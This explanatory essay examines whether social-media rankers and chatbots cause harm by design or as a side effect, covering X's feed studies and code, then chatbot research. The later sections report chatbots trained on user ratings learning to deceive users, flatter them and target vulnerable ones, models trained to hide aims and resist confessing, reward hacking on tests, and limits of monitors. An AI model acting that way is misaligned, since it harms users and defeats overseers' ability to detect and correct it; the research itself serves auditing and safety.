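These ratings are evidence against the explanation that the algorithm was just giving people the politics they wanted. They are weaker evidence of what people enjoy, since someone may disapprove of angry tweets in a survey and still seek them out. A tilt towards one party is also a poor explanation, because hostility to the other side rose for both left-leaning and right-leaning users. Engagement optimization explains that pattern fairly well, but Milli and colleagues did not compare tweets with equal predicted engagement, so they can't exclude a rule that favoured hostile tweets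 directly.

The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much the person said they wanted to see them. The new feed was less hostile, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People therefore say they want some of the hostile tweets that the algorithm shows them.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the signal responsible. In September and October 2024 they collected posts from the feeds of 715 American users of X and asked the users about their basic values, such as tradition, security, caring and independence. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account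 more likely to reach the algorithmic feed. The algorithm favoured posts expressing tradition, conformity and security, and demoted those expressing care for others and for nature.

To compare this with what people valued, they ranked 19 values for each person and correlated that ranking with other rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and −1 means one reverses the other.

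| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | no party difference | no party difference | 0.302 |
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 | −0.150 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 | |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 | |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 | |

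People followed, liked and reposted accounts and posts that broadly shared their values. The algorithm amplified posts that tended to conflict with those values, especially for Democrats. In a replication, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the skew. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions they recorded, but in the code that X released in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If all the other reactions were likes, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total score. A Democrat who argues with a post about traditional values would therefore lead the system to show more such posts, which would lead to more arguments. This could happen without anyone at X wanting it and without the system having learned to make people angry.

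The evidence for the most important step in this loop is thin. The study recorded 961 reactions from 149 people, so if 6.8% were replies, the result rests on about 65 replies. The researchers say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. The party gap could also have another source. The posts that drew the most reactions across X expressed values closer to Republicans' values, so an algorithm that promoted whatever was popular would serve Democrats worse even if they never replied to anything. Under that explanation, the supply of posts and other users' choices would account for much of the gap.

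404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that X did not respond to a request for comment on the study. But Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, replied in a post on X. Bier wrote that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger, and that the company had been "aware that angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". Bier added that in July 2026 the company had multiplied the reply predictor by 15 for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.

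This is an unusually direct admission of a side effect. If Bier's figure is right, it also provides part of the missing causal test, because changing how X treated replies changed how much ragebait people saw. X has published no data to check the figure, and the statement is about anger, not the gap between the parties. As with Facebook's 2018 formula, the extra ragebait became a foreseen side effect once staff knew about it and could have reduced it. Bier said when the problem was fixed, but not when it was discovered.

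Twitter's algorithm favored the right before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological one, which later allowed its researchers to compare the two. Bekavac and Mayer note that Twitter's own study, published earlier in 2022, found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Musk therefore can't be the original cause of the skew, and the conservative shift in users' opinions that Gauthier and colleagues found in a 2023 experiment isn't enough to blame him for it. But the earlier skew doesn't rule out a later push in the same direction, or show whether engagement caused the skew in the first place.

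### Musk's tweets in February 2023

The strongest evidence for a deliberate choice concerns one account, Elon Musk's. Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, compared views of his tweets with views of President Biden's over a few days in February 2023 when Musk was openly discussing changes to Twitter's algorithm. From 13 to 16 February, views of Musk's tweets rose to about four standard deviations above their baseline from the first week of the month, while views of Biden's showed no such rise.

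Musk's likes also went up, but his likes per view did not, and the same was true of other reactions. Gravino and colleagues conclude that the rise in views wasn't caused by the tweets becoming more engaging. This is about as close to the residual test as public data allow. It falls short because likes per view measure how the actual viewers reacted, and we can't tell from a single comparison account whether a general change to the ranker happened to benefit Musk.

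Milli and colleagues' data from 11 to 27 February help with the second problem because they include every account shown to the 806 users. Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the algorithmic feeds (about one tweet in 12) and 151 times in the chronological ones (about one in 115). The account with the next-largest gain appeared only 144 more times in the algorithmic feeds than in the chronological ones. A general rule would have to be unusual to help one account so much more than all the others.

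Graham and Andrejevic (2024) recount reports that Musk had around 80 engineers boost his posts after Biden's tweet about the Super Bowl outperformed his own. Musk then posted a picture of one woman, labelled "Elon's tweets", force-feeding another, labelled "Twitter". Graham and Andrejevic read this as an apparent confirmation, but Musk called the reporting false. A deliberate boost still seems much more likely than a side effect. However, the reported motive was vanity, and boosting one person's posts is not the same as planning to help a party, even if those posts lean to one side.

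### A break on 13 July 2024

The next suspected boost was harder to interpret. In *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, Graham and Andrejevic report a sudden rise in engagement with Musk's account around 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Donald Trump. They looked for a structural break, a point where the usual level of engagement changes.

Their method adds up how far each observation lies from the average of the whole series:

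$$S_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(x_i-\bar x)$$

Suppose an account gets 10 million views a day for four days and 20 million a day for the next four. The average is 15 million. A running total of each day's difference from that average falls by 5 million a day to −20 million on day 4, then climbs back to zero by day 8. Its lowest point marks the break. Ordinary ups and downs also produce a lowest point, so an analyst has to check that the dip is deeper than chance would produce, for example by shuffling the days many times and repeating the calculation.

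After finding the date, Graham and Andrejevic compared the change in Musk's figures with the change for other prominent political accounts, including those of Tucker Carlson, Donald Trump Jr., Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the others' increase from Musk's, which removes the effect of anything that affected all the accounts equally.

| Increase after the break | Musk | Other accounts |
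|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% |

Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, puts the extra gain at about 6.4 million views per post.

The date makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm change caused the jump. A gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally on 13 July, and Musk posted his endorsement shortly afterwards. The shooting drew attention to political accounts of every kind. The endorsement made Musk a leading figure in the campaign, which gave people a new reason to read and share his posts in particular. If staff changed the algorithm on the same day, all three causes would appear as one jump in the graph. More precise dating wouldn't help much, because the shooting and the endorsement came so close together.

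Subtracting the other accounts' increase controls for the general rise in attention but not for the new interest in Musk. Controlling for that interest would require a comparison with someone who became equally important to the election overnight but didn't own the platform, and no such person existed. The period after the break also ran until late October, long enough for the campaign to change in many other ways.

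If the percentages describe total increases, Musk's likes per view rose by about 20% (2.86/2.38) and those of the other accounts by about 46% (2.30/1.57). In February 2023, Musk's rate had stayed flat. The rise in 2024 suggests that audiences had become keener, as one would expect after an attempted assassination. Musk's smaller rise could mean that X was also pushing his posts to people who cared less about them. It could equally mean that Musk, who was famous and new to campaigning, attracted many casual readers.

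Data from outside X could help a little. If searches for Musk's name rose on Google as much as views did on X, a general surge of interest would be the simpler explanation. But this isn't a clean control, because people who see a lot of someone on one platform look that person up elsewhere. Gravino and colleagues found that Google searches also peaked during the boost of February 2023.

The evidence for a boost to a whole party is weaker. Graham and Andrejevic compared five popular Republican accounts with five Democratic ones, using 56,184 posts, and found a break in the data on 14 July. The Republican accounts already had more views before that date and gained about 950,000 more afterwards. Retweets did not differ significantly between the parties. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the report, told Iyer's publication that it was hard to know whether the pattern was "intentional or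 a quirk of a warped algorithm".

Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 raises the same problem. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that engagement with contentious accounts rose after the purchase and stayed higher, and that the rise was larger than for users in general. The purchase could have raised engagement by itself, because such users saw it as a sign that they were welcome. The study could not separate this effect from any algorithmic boost.

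For July 2024, a record of the changes engineers made to the ranker that week would settle the question. If it showed no relevant change, the explanation would have to be the news and the audience. If it showed a multiplier for Musk's account, the coincidence of dates would hardly be needed as evidence.

### Reading the ranking code

X has published large parts of its ranking code, so researchers can answer some questions about choice directly. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code to the data behind it. They also checked whether the live feed could reach each component, because a release may contain old code that no longer runs.

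The 2023 code explicitly boosted users who paid for a blue checkmark, multiplying their scores by 4 for readers who followed them and by 2 for readers who didn't. Two posts with the same predicted engagement could therefore differ fourfold in score, and anyone reading the code can see this difference without a statistical test. Somebody chose the boost, but the code doesn't show whether the aim was political or just to sell subscriptions.

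In the 2025 release, the boost for paying authors is gone or sits in code that no longer runs. Whether an author has paid is still an input to the model that predicts engagement, but the release doesn't include that model, so outsiders can't tell whether paying raises a post's score, lowers it or has no effect. If the model has learned that subscribers' posts get more reactions, the effect of paying would now be counted as predicted engagement, and none of it would show up as unexplained skew.

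When the feature is switched on, X's language model Grok labels each post in the ranking pipeline as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is used only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. The system can also log how many posts of each kind it showed to each user, but that logging is off by default and the live setting isn't public. If X has turned it on, the company has a running count of the political mix in its users' feeds and could hardly claim to be unaware of a skew, though this wouldn't show that it wanted one.

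The release leaves out most of what a residual test would need. It lists 30 weights for different kinds of engagement, all set to zero by default, because X sets the real values elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer count 13 places where running code depends on something missing, including the ranking models and Grok's instructions. They also found 36 references to settings that the release no longer defines, all in old code that the live feed can't reach. Those settings include filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who didn't check whether the code was live might have reported such filters as current policy.

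The published code can't show what happened in July 2024 either. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but after its first release this repository had only two substantial updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. A temporary boost could have been added and removed between those updates without appearing in the published code.

Newer releases of X's code may be more useful. X published a rewritten version in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. In December 2026 Mick, a user who follows the updates, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a predicted like was worth 0.708 points, while a prediction that the reader would not be interested subtracted 55.72, up from 43.2 in August. Mick also describes a rule that labels posts designed to attract replies and removes the points they would have earned from predicted replies. One switch is missing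 from the public code, so the rule may not yet be live. If it is, X is now trying to reduce the side effect that Epstein and colleagues suspected.

A dated series of weights would help researchers study structural breaks. They could check whether a jump in some accounts' reach followed a change in the code, and whether the change was large enough to explain the jump. They would still have to trust that the published code is the code that runs.

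### Internal records and company experiments

Code rarely shows why a company chose a formula, so investigators have to look for the reasons in the company's records. Suppose engineers compared three weights for replies and found that all three kept people on the platform equally long, but one gave conservative posts 20% more reach. If managers picked that one and wrote in a message that they did so for the extra reach, the tilt was deliberate, even though the ranker applies the same formula to every post. If they never looked at the political results, the tilt was a side effect, and if they saw the results but didn't care, it was a foreseen side effect.

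Criminal investigators can demand records that researchers can't. In July 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation into whether X had manipulated its algorithm, and in February 2026 investigators searched the company's Paris offices. X denies wrongdoing and has called the investigation politically motivated. The existence of an investigation doesn't establish manipulation, and even proof that staff changed the ranker wouldn't show why, since every platform changes its ranker routinely. The most useful records would show who asked for a particular change, what they expected it to do, and whether they kept it after seeing the results. A multiplier for named accounts or for one party would be strong evidence of a deliberate tilt. A memo warning that replies favoured one side would show only that staff knew about the skew, unless someone had answered that it was intended.

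A company's experiments can provide unusually good evidence of what it knew, because random assignment lets it measure the effects of its own choices. News reports in August 2026 described a TikTok experiment that withheld a safety feature from some users. Such a test may have an innocent reason, since withholding a feature from some users is the standard way to find out whether it works. To interpret the experiment, we need to know what staff already believed and what they measured. If they had good evidence that the feature prevented harm, they knowingly put the users without it at risk. If they recorded watch time but not harm, they were probably trying to find out how much the feature would reduce watch time.

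The decision after the experiment matters more. Suppose that users without the feature watched 2% more and reported 30% more harmful contacts, and that the company then dropped the feature for everyone. Its managers could no longer say that they hadn't foreseen the harm. They may still not have wanted it, because the extra watch time is enough to explain the decision. Showing that the harm was the aim would require evidence that they would have dropped the feature even if they could have kept it and still gained the watch time, and that they had no other reason to drop it, such as saving the cost of running it.

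## Chatbots trained on user feedback or given hidden aims

Chatbots are easier to test than feeds. Even a platform's own staff can't show the same user the same feed twice, because seeing it once changes the user, and other people's reactions keep changing the ranker. With a chatbot, an auditor can rerun a conversation with one fact changed, such as the user's age, and the first run won't affect the second if the memory feature is off. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also train it themselves, so they know exactly what they rewarded.

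Chatbot replies are partly random, so comparing one pair of them proves little. Suppose two sets of 100 runs differ only in whether a note describes the user as trusting or independent. If the chatbot encourages him to gamble in 60 runs when the note says "trusting" and in 5 when it says "independent", the change in the note caused the difference.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to earn good ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was already safety-trained, and did not tell it to manipulate anyone.

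| Setting | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Any reply that didn't mention the error (the booking tool always failed, which the user couldn't see) | Claim success, question whether the user should go at all, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
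| Advice | The conversation after they had taken a risky step, such as trying smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |
| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with the most extreme views |

In each round, the model talked for one or two exchanges with each of many simulated users, played by another language model that rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model towards the first and away from the second before the next round.

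Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because the method can only reinforce replies that the model produces, and the model initially behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered whether to sell medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to monitor the inventory. Problematic behaviour also rose in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

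Only some of this behaviour is learned influence. In the booking setting, the user's false belief that the booking went through earns the good rating, so training rewards the system for creating that belief. In the advice setting, the user's decision to smoke leads to better ratings later in the same conversation. But a therapy conversation ends after one reply, and the user rates the encouragement itself. Whether the user then gambles more has no effect on the score, so any extra gambling is a side effect, although it may be the worst harm in the study. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than tampering because the model mostly exploits the way users already rate and doesn't need to change their values.

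The researchers also tried using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter let these replies through even though its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. We would expect this switch if training was selecting for good ratings and lying was just one way to get them.

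### When only 2% of users are exploitable

Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy-talk experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rewarded encouragement, and notes about them suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others rewarded sound advice, and their notes suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the rest appropriate advice.

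Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. A chatbot would get the highest ratings by encouraging the gameable users and giving everyone else sound advice.

| Strategy | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 8.02 |

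Targeting raises the average by 0.1, which would look like a minor improvement on a company's dashboard, but in a service with a million users, targeting would lead to harmful advice for 20,000 of them.

The strategy works only if the model can tell the users apart. If $p$ is the chance that a particular user is gameable, encouragement earns more when

$$9p+2(1-p)>4p+8(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 0.55. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were gameable but all of them had the same kind of opening message and notes, so the model could identify them only from how they talked. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. With 2% gameable users and the same error rates, 93% of the harmful replies would go to people who rate them badly, and training would presumably make the model more cautious. Williams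 and colleagues likewise expect the rates to depend on the mix of users. The 2% result therefore seems to need fairly clear cues, which the notes supplied. A commercial chatbot that remembers past conversations might have such cues too.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. On two benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one for toxic language, the trained models often scored no worse than the original, even when every user in training had been gameable. With 2% gameable users, the difference disappeared. This is expected because general benchmarks contain few prompts from users like those targeted. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the models' benchmark scores but did little to reduce harmful replies in therapy conversations, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

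### Is the targeting deliberate?

To illustrate the targeting, Williams and colleagues gave the model trained with 2% gameable users two openings that differed only in the user's character traits. The model encouraged one user's harmful habit but not the other's. The traits must have caused the difference, since the topic, the wording of the request and a general tendency to agree with people can't explain it.

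However, swapping a trait shows what triggers a behaviour, but not its purpose. In another of their experiments, the two kinds of user differed only in their favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to encourage harm in people who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target the gullible. Liking red doesn't make anyone easier to manipulate. The model only had to learn that harmful encouragement earned good ratings when red was mentioned. Such a simple association would pass the swap test as easily as a plan to exploit vulnerable people.

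The researchers suggest that the model was slower with gullible users because signs of gullibility may make it more careful. If so, the ratings overcame the caution it had learned in earlier training.

The colour experiment also avoids a measurement problem. The language model that judged the replies counted encouragement of milder habits, such as overeating, as harmful only if the user was visibly gullible. Changing that trait could therefore change the verdict even if the reply stayed the same. With colours, the verdict should not depend on which of the two users received the reply, though the judge will miss some harmful replies to both.

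A test closer to the behavioural definition of intent would keep the user the same but guarantee the rating. For instance, the prompt could state that the user has already given a thumbs-up and can't change it. If the encouragement stopped, the model was probably using it to get the rating. If it continued, the result would be inconclusive, as with a fixed ranker, and the rating would have to be guaranteed before training. Every reply would then earn the same score, so training would have nothing to reinforce.

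The experiment with two kinds of user already comes close to that second version. The same training produced harmful replies for users who rewarded them and sound advice for users who didn't. This is good evidence that the ratings caused the behaviour, whether or not the finished model represents those ratings.

### What the model wrote about its reasons

Unlike feeds, chatbots can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Williams and colleagues gave one of their models a scratchpad hidden from users. The model had been trained on therapy conversations in which 10% of users were gameable. They compared its reasoning about two copies of the same user, one with gameable traits and one without.

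In its reasoning, the model almost always defended the harmful reply as good for the user. It often also planned to manipulate or deceive the user, supposedly for the user's own benefit. In rare cases it stated an openly harmful motive with no such excuse. It sometimes misread the user's description in a way that made the justification fit, and its reasoning almost never stopped it from giving the harmful reply. When the researchers confronted it about treating users differently, it tended to either refuse to continue or "admit" that it tailored its replies.

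The passages about manipulation are weaker evidence of intent than they appear. The model had no scratchpad during training, so the ratings reinforced the harmful replies without any written reasoning before them, and the justifications came later. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do. They also cite earlier findings that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and they draw no firm conclusion about intent.

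An experimenter could rewrite the scratchpad to conclude that the user should stop gambling, then see whether the model's reply changes. If the model still encourages him, the written reasons weren't causing the reply. If the reply changes, they were at least part of the cause.

For newer models, written reasoning may reveal less. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) states that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. The absence of a manipulative aim in a model's written reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model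 has no such aim.

### From simulated users to real people

No real person rated anything in the training study, which is its main weakness. In three of the four settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct played both the user and the chatbot in the main experiments, so the model may partly have learned to get high ratings from a copy of itself. The researchers also chose settings in which they expected trouble. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for users to become happier with a chatbot after taking its bad advice. The study shows that ordinary training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in commercial products.

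Repeating the experiment with real users would be expensive, and encouraging them to gamble or drink would be unethical. Williams and colleagues point instead to a lower-stakes study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made language models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right.

Researchers can more easily measure how a finished model affects real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers separately measure how often the AI uses manipulative cues (propensity) and how much participants' beliefs or behaviour change (efficacy). Two groups talk to the AI, while a control group makes the same decisions after reading fixed information cards.

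The separation is useful because a model may use many manipulative cues without persuading anyone, or change many minds with few cues. But a larger change among people who talked to the AI isn't enough to show that manipulation worked, because a chatbot that answered questions honestly might also change more minds than a card does. A chatbot that gave the same information without the cues would be a better baseline for testing whether manipulation worked.

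Neither measure identifies the source of the behaviour. A model might use guilt or false urgency because an operator told it to, because training on users' ratings reinforced these tactics, or because it imitates persuasive human writing. Comparing the same model with and without an instruction to persuade would isolate the effect of the operator's instruction. Separating the other two causes would require comparing the model before and after training on ratings.

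### Two incidents in the spring of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended". The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

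Weakening the primary signal can change which reply scores highest, even if nobody's opinion of the replies changes. In a hypothetical example, the primary signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on the primary signal and on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
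| 50% and 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 |

OpenAI had also compared the new version with the old one on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. But such comparisons count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so a model trained to get thumbs-up would be expected to do well in them, and they couldn't independently check whether the training had gone wrong.

OpenAI says the flattery was a side effect of trying to make a model that users liked. We have only the company's word for this, but the account is plausible because it includes details that embarrass OpenAI. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company didn't test for it before the launch. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and the company launched it anyway because users had liked it.

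This shows that OpenAI knew of a risk, but not that it knew what this update would do. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. If OpenAI had kept the update because people enjoyed it, the flattery would have become a foreseen side effect.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and each of the changes had looked beneficial on its own. To find out how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, the company would have to retrain the model without it and change nothing else. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should discourage empty flattery if people tire of it, but as with recommenders, a score that includes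 people's later reactions can also reward a system for changing those people.

Two weeks later, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began writing about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how, when asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, Grok explained the claim and an anti-apartheid song.

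xAI traced this to an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. Its statement, reproduced in part by IT-Online, dates the change to 14 May and explains that it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the change had bypassed its review process. xAI promised further checks on employees' changes and published Grok's prompts.

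The replies are evidence that someone had given Grok an instruction. Training on user ratings is unlikely to teach a chatbot to answer a baseball question with South African politics, since the person asking gains nothing from it. The quick fix is weaker evidence. Grok stopped within a few hours, but changing a prompt can also reduce behavior that came from training, as it did when OpenAI substantially reduced GPT-4o's flattery.

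Somebody therefore wanted Grok to discuss this topic, though not necessarily xAI. If the change was unauthorized, as xAI maintains, the aim belonged to whoever made it. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. Even if both explanations are true, by May the company had reason to expect that someone could add a political instruction to the prompt without authorization.

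Once the prompts are public, outsiders can test a suspicious line by asking the same questions with and without it and comparing the answers. This test can't detect a line that appears only in the live version.

### Looking for an aim that someone planted

Grok's instruction was easy to notice because it produced absurd replies. To test whether auditors can detect something subtler, researchers train a model to have a hidden aim, then ask people who don't know the aim to find it. In a 2025 study, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. In another 2025 study, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only send prompts and read the replies failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

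People can't repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They trained versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version tries to make users emotionally attached to it, another quietly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third criticizes proposals to regulate AI. They trained in each behaviour in two ways, using either sample conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

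The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the model's standing instructions and chat with it. In most conditions, the agent had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run succeeded if any of them matched. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
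| A helper model gets the target to write users' messages instead of replies | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Flattery and attempts to create an emotional bond appeared in ordinary replies, so the agent found them reliably by chatting. This is encouraging, because training on user ratings could well produce such behaviour. The agent had more trouble when a behaviour depended on who was asking. For example, it rarely discovered by chatting that one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally.

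That model resembles the chatbot that targeted 2% of its users, and it shows a limitation of swapping a single fact about the user. Williams and colleagues knew which trait to change because they had chosen it themselves, but an outside auditor might change a user's age, sex, job and politics without ever trying the employer. Getting the model to write users' messages largely solved this problem, because many of the users it invented claimed to work for Anthropic. The agent learned from this which fact to vary, and it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two models with the weaker training against confessing.

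How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success at least as much as which tool it used. Averaged across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that behaviours that arise more diffusely in training would be even harder to find. Sycophancy learned from millions of thumbs-up ratings might be an example.

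The success rates also don't measure false alarms, because every model had something to find. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chatbots have a hidden aim, and an audit detects 58% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 29 chatbots correctly and 95 wrongly. The experiment did produce false leads, since models altered to be more honest often generated confessions to faults they didn't have.

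### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for an aim in its internal activity as well as in its replies. One AuditBench tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into features that people can label. The agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with plain chatting, and in 8 with the autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and regulation. But two of the prompting tools, which need no access to the model's internal activity, led to success in 15.

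Overall, the internal tools helped the agent with the models that were easiest to audit but made it slightly less successful with those trained more heavily against confessing. Part of the difficulty was that the agent struggled to use the evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions instead of following up on them.

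*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Two copies of a model are trained together. The first writes a description of a snapshot of the model's activity, and the second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Both get a higher reward for a better reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity. When auditing an intentionally misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents with the comparison methods, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The tool also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't mention this.

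The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a fluent description of a model's motives could be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check their case studies with independent methods. The descriptions can include user traits the model has inferred, such as gender or occupation. In the therapy example, a description might show that the model had judged a user gullible just before encouraging him to gamble. To show that this judgment affected the reply, researchers would still have to alter that part of the model's activity and see whether the advice changed.

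Anthropic already relies on such methods. Lindsey writes that its investigations of misbehaviour often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which facts in its context drove the decision. Anthropic also runs monitors in its products that work by translating internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Internal evidence can also show what a round of training changed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original and finds that this helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours. If a chatbot had become manipulative, the comparison might identify the neurons involved. An auditor would still need the training data to find out whether staff had written examples of manipulation or users had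 rewarded it with a thumbs-up.

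## What stopped researchers from finding out

Companies rarely let outside auditors see a chatbot's training data, and most of the other tests that could tell the four explanations apart also need something only the operator has.

| What outsiders usually lack | The test they can't run without it | What they do instead |
|---|---|---|
| The ranker's predictions for every candidate post | Comparing posts from two political sides at equal predicted engagement | Adjust for public likes, which rise with exposure |
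| The probability with which the ranker showed each item | Estimating from logs how people would react to another ranking | Simulate the users |
| The power to retrain the system | Checking whether it would behave differently if users' tastes couldn't change | Train toy recommenders |
| The power to randomize one part of the live ranker | Finding out which part changes people | Reorder feeds in the user's browser |
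| Internal messages and test results | Establishing what staff wanted or knew | Rely on leaks and court cases |

### Code without the model

When Twitter published its ranking code on 31 March 2023, it withheld the trained models that predict how likely a user is to like or reply to a post. Outsiders therefore couldn't see these predictions, and a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in one of them can change which post ranks higher. The published weights were 13.5 points for a reply and 0.5 for a like. A post with a 4% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.047. A second post with a 2% chance of a like and a 0.3% chance of a reply scores 0.0505 and ranks higher. If the second post's chance of a reply were also 0.2%, it would score 0.037 and rank lower.

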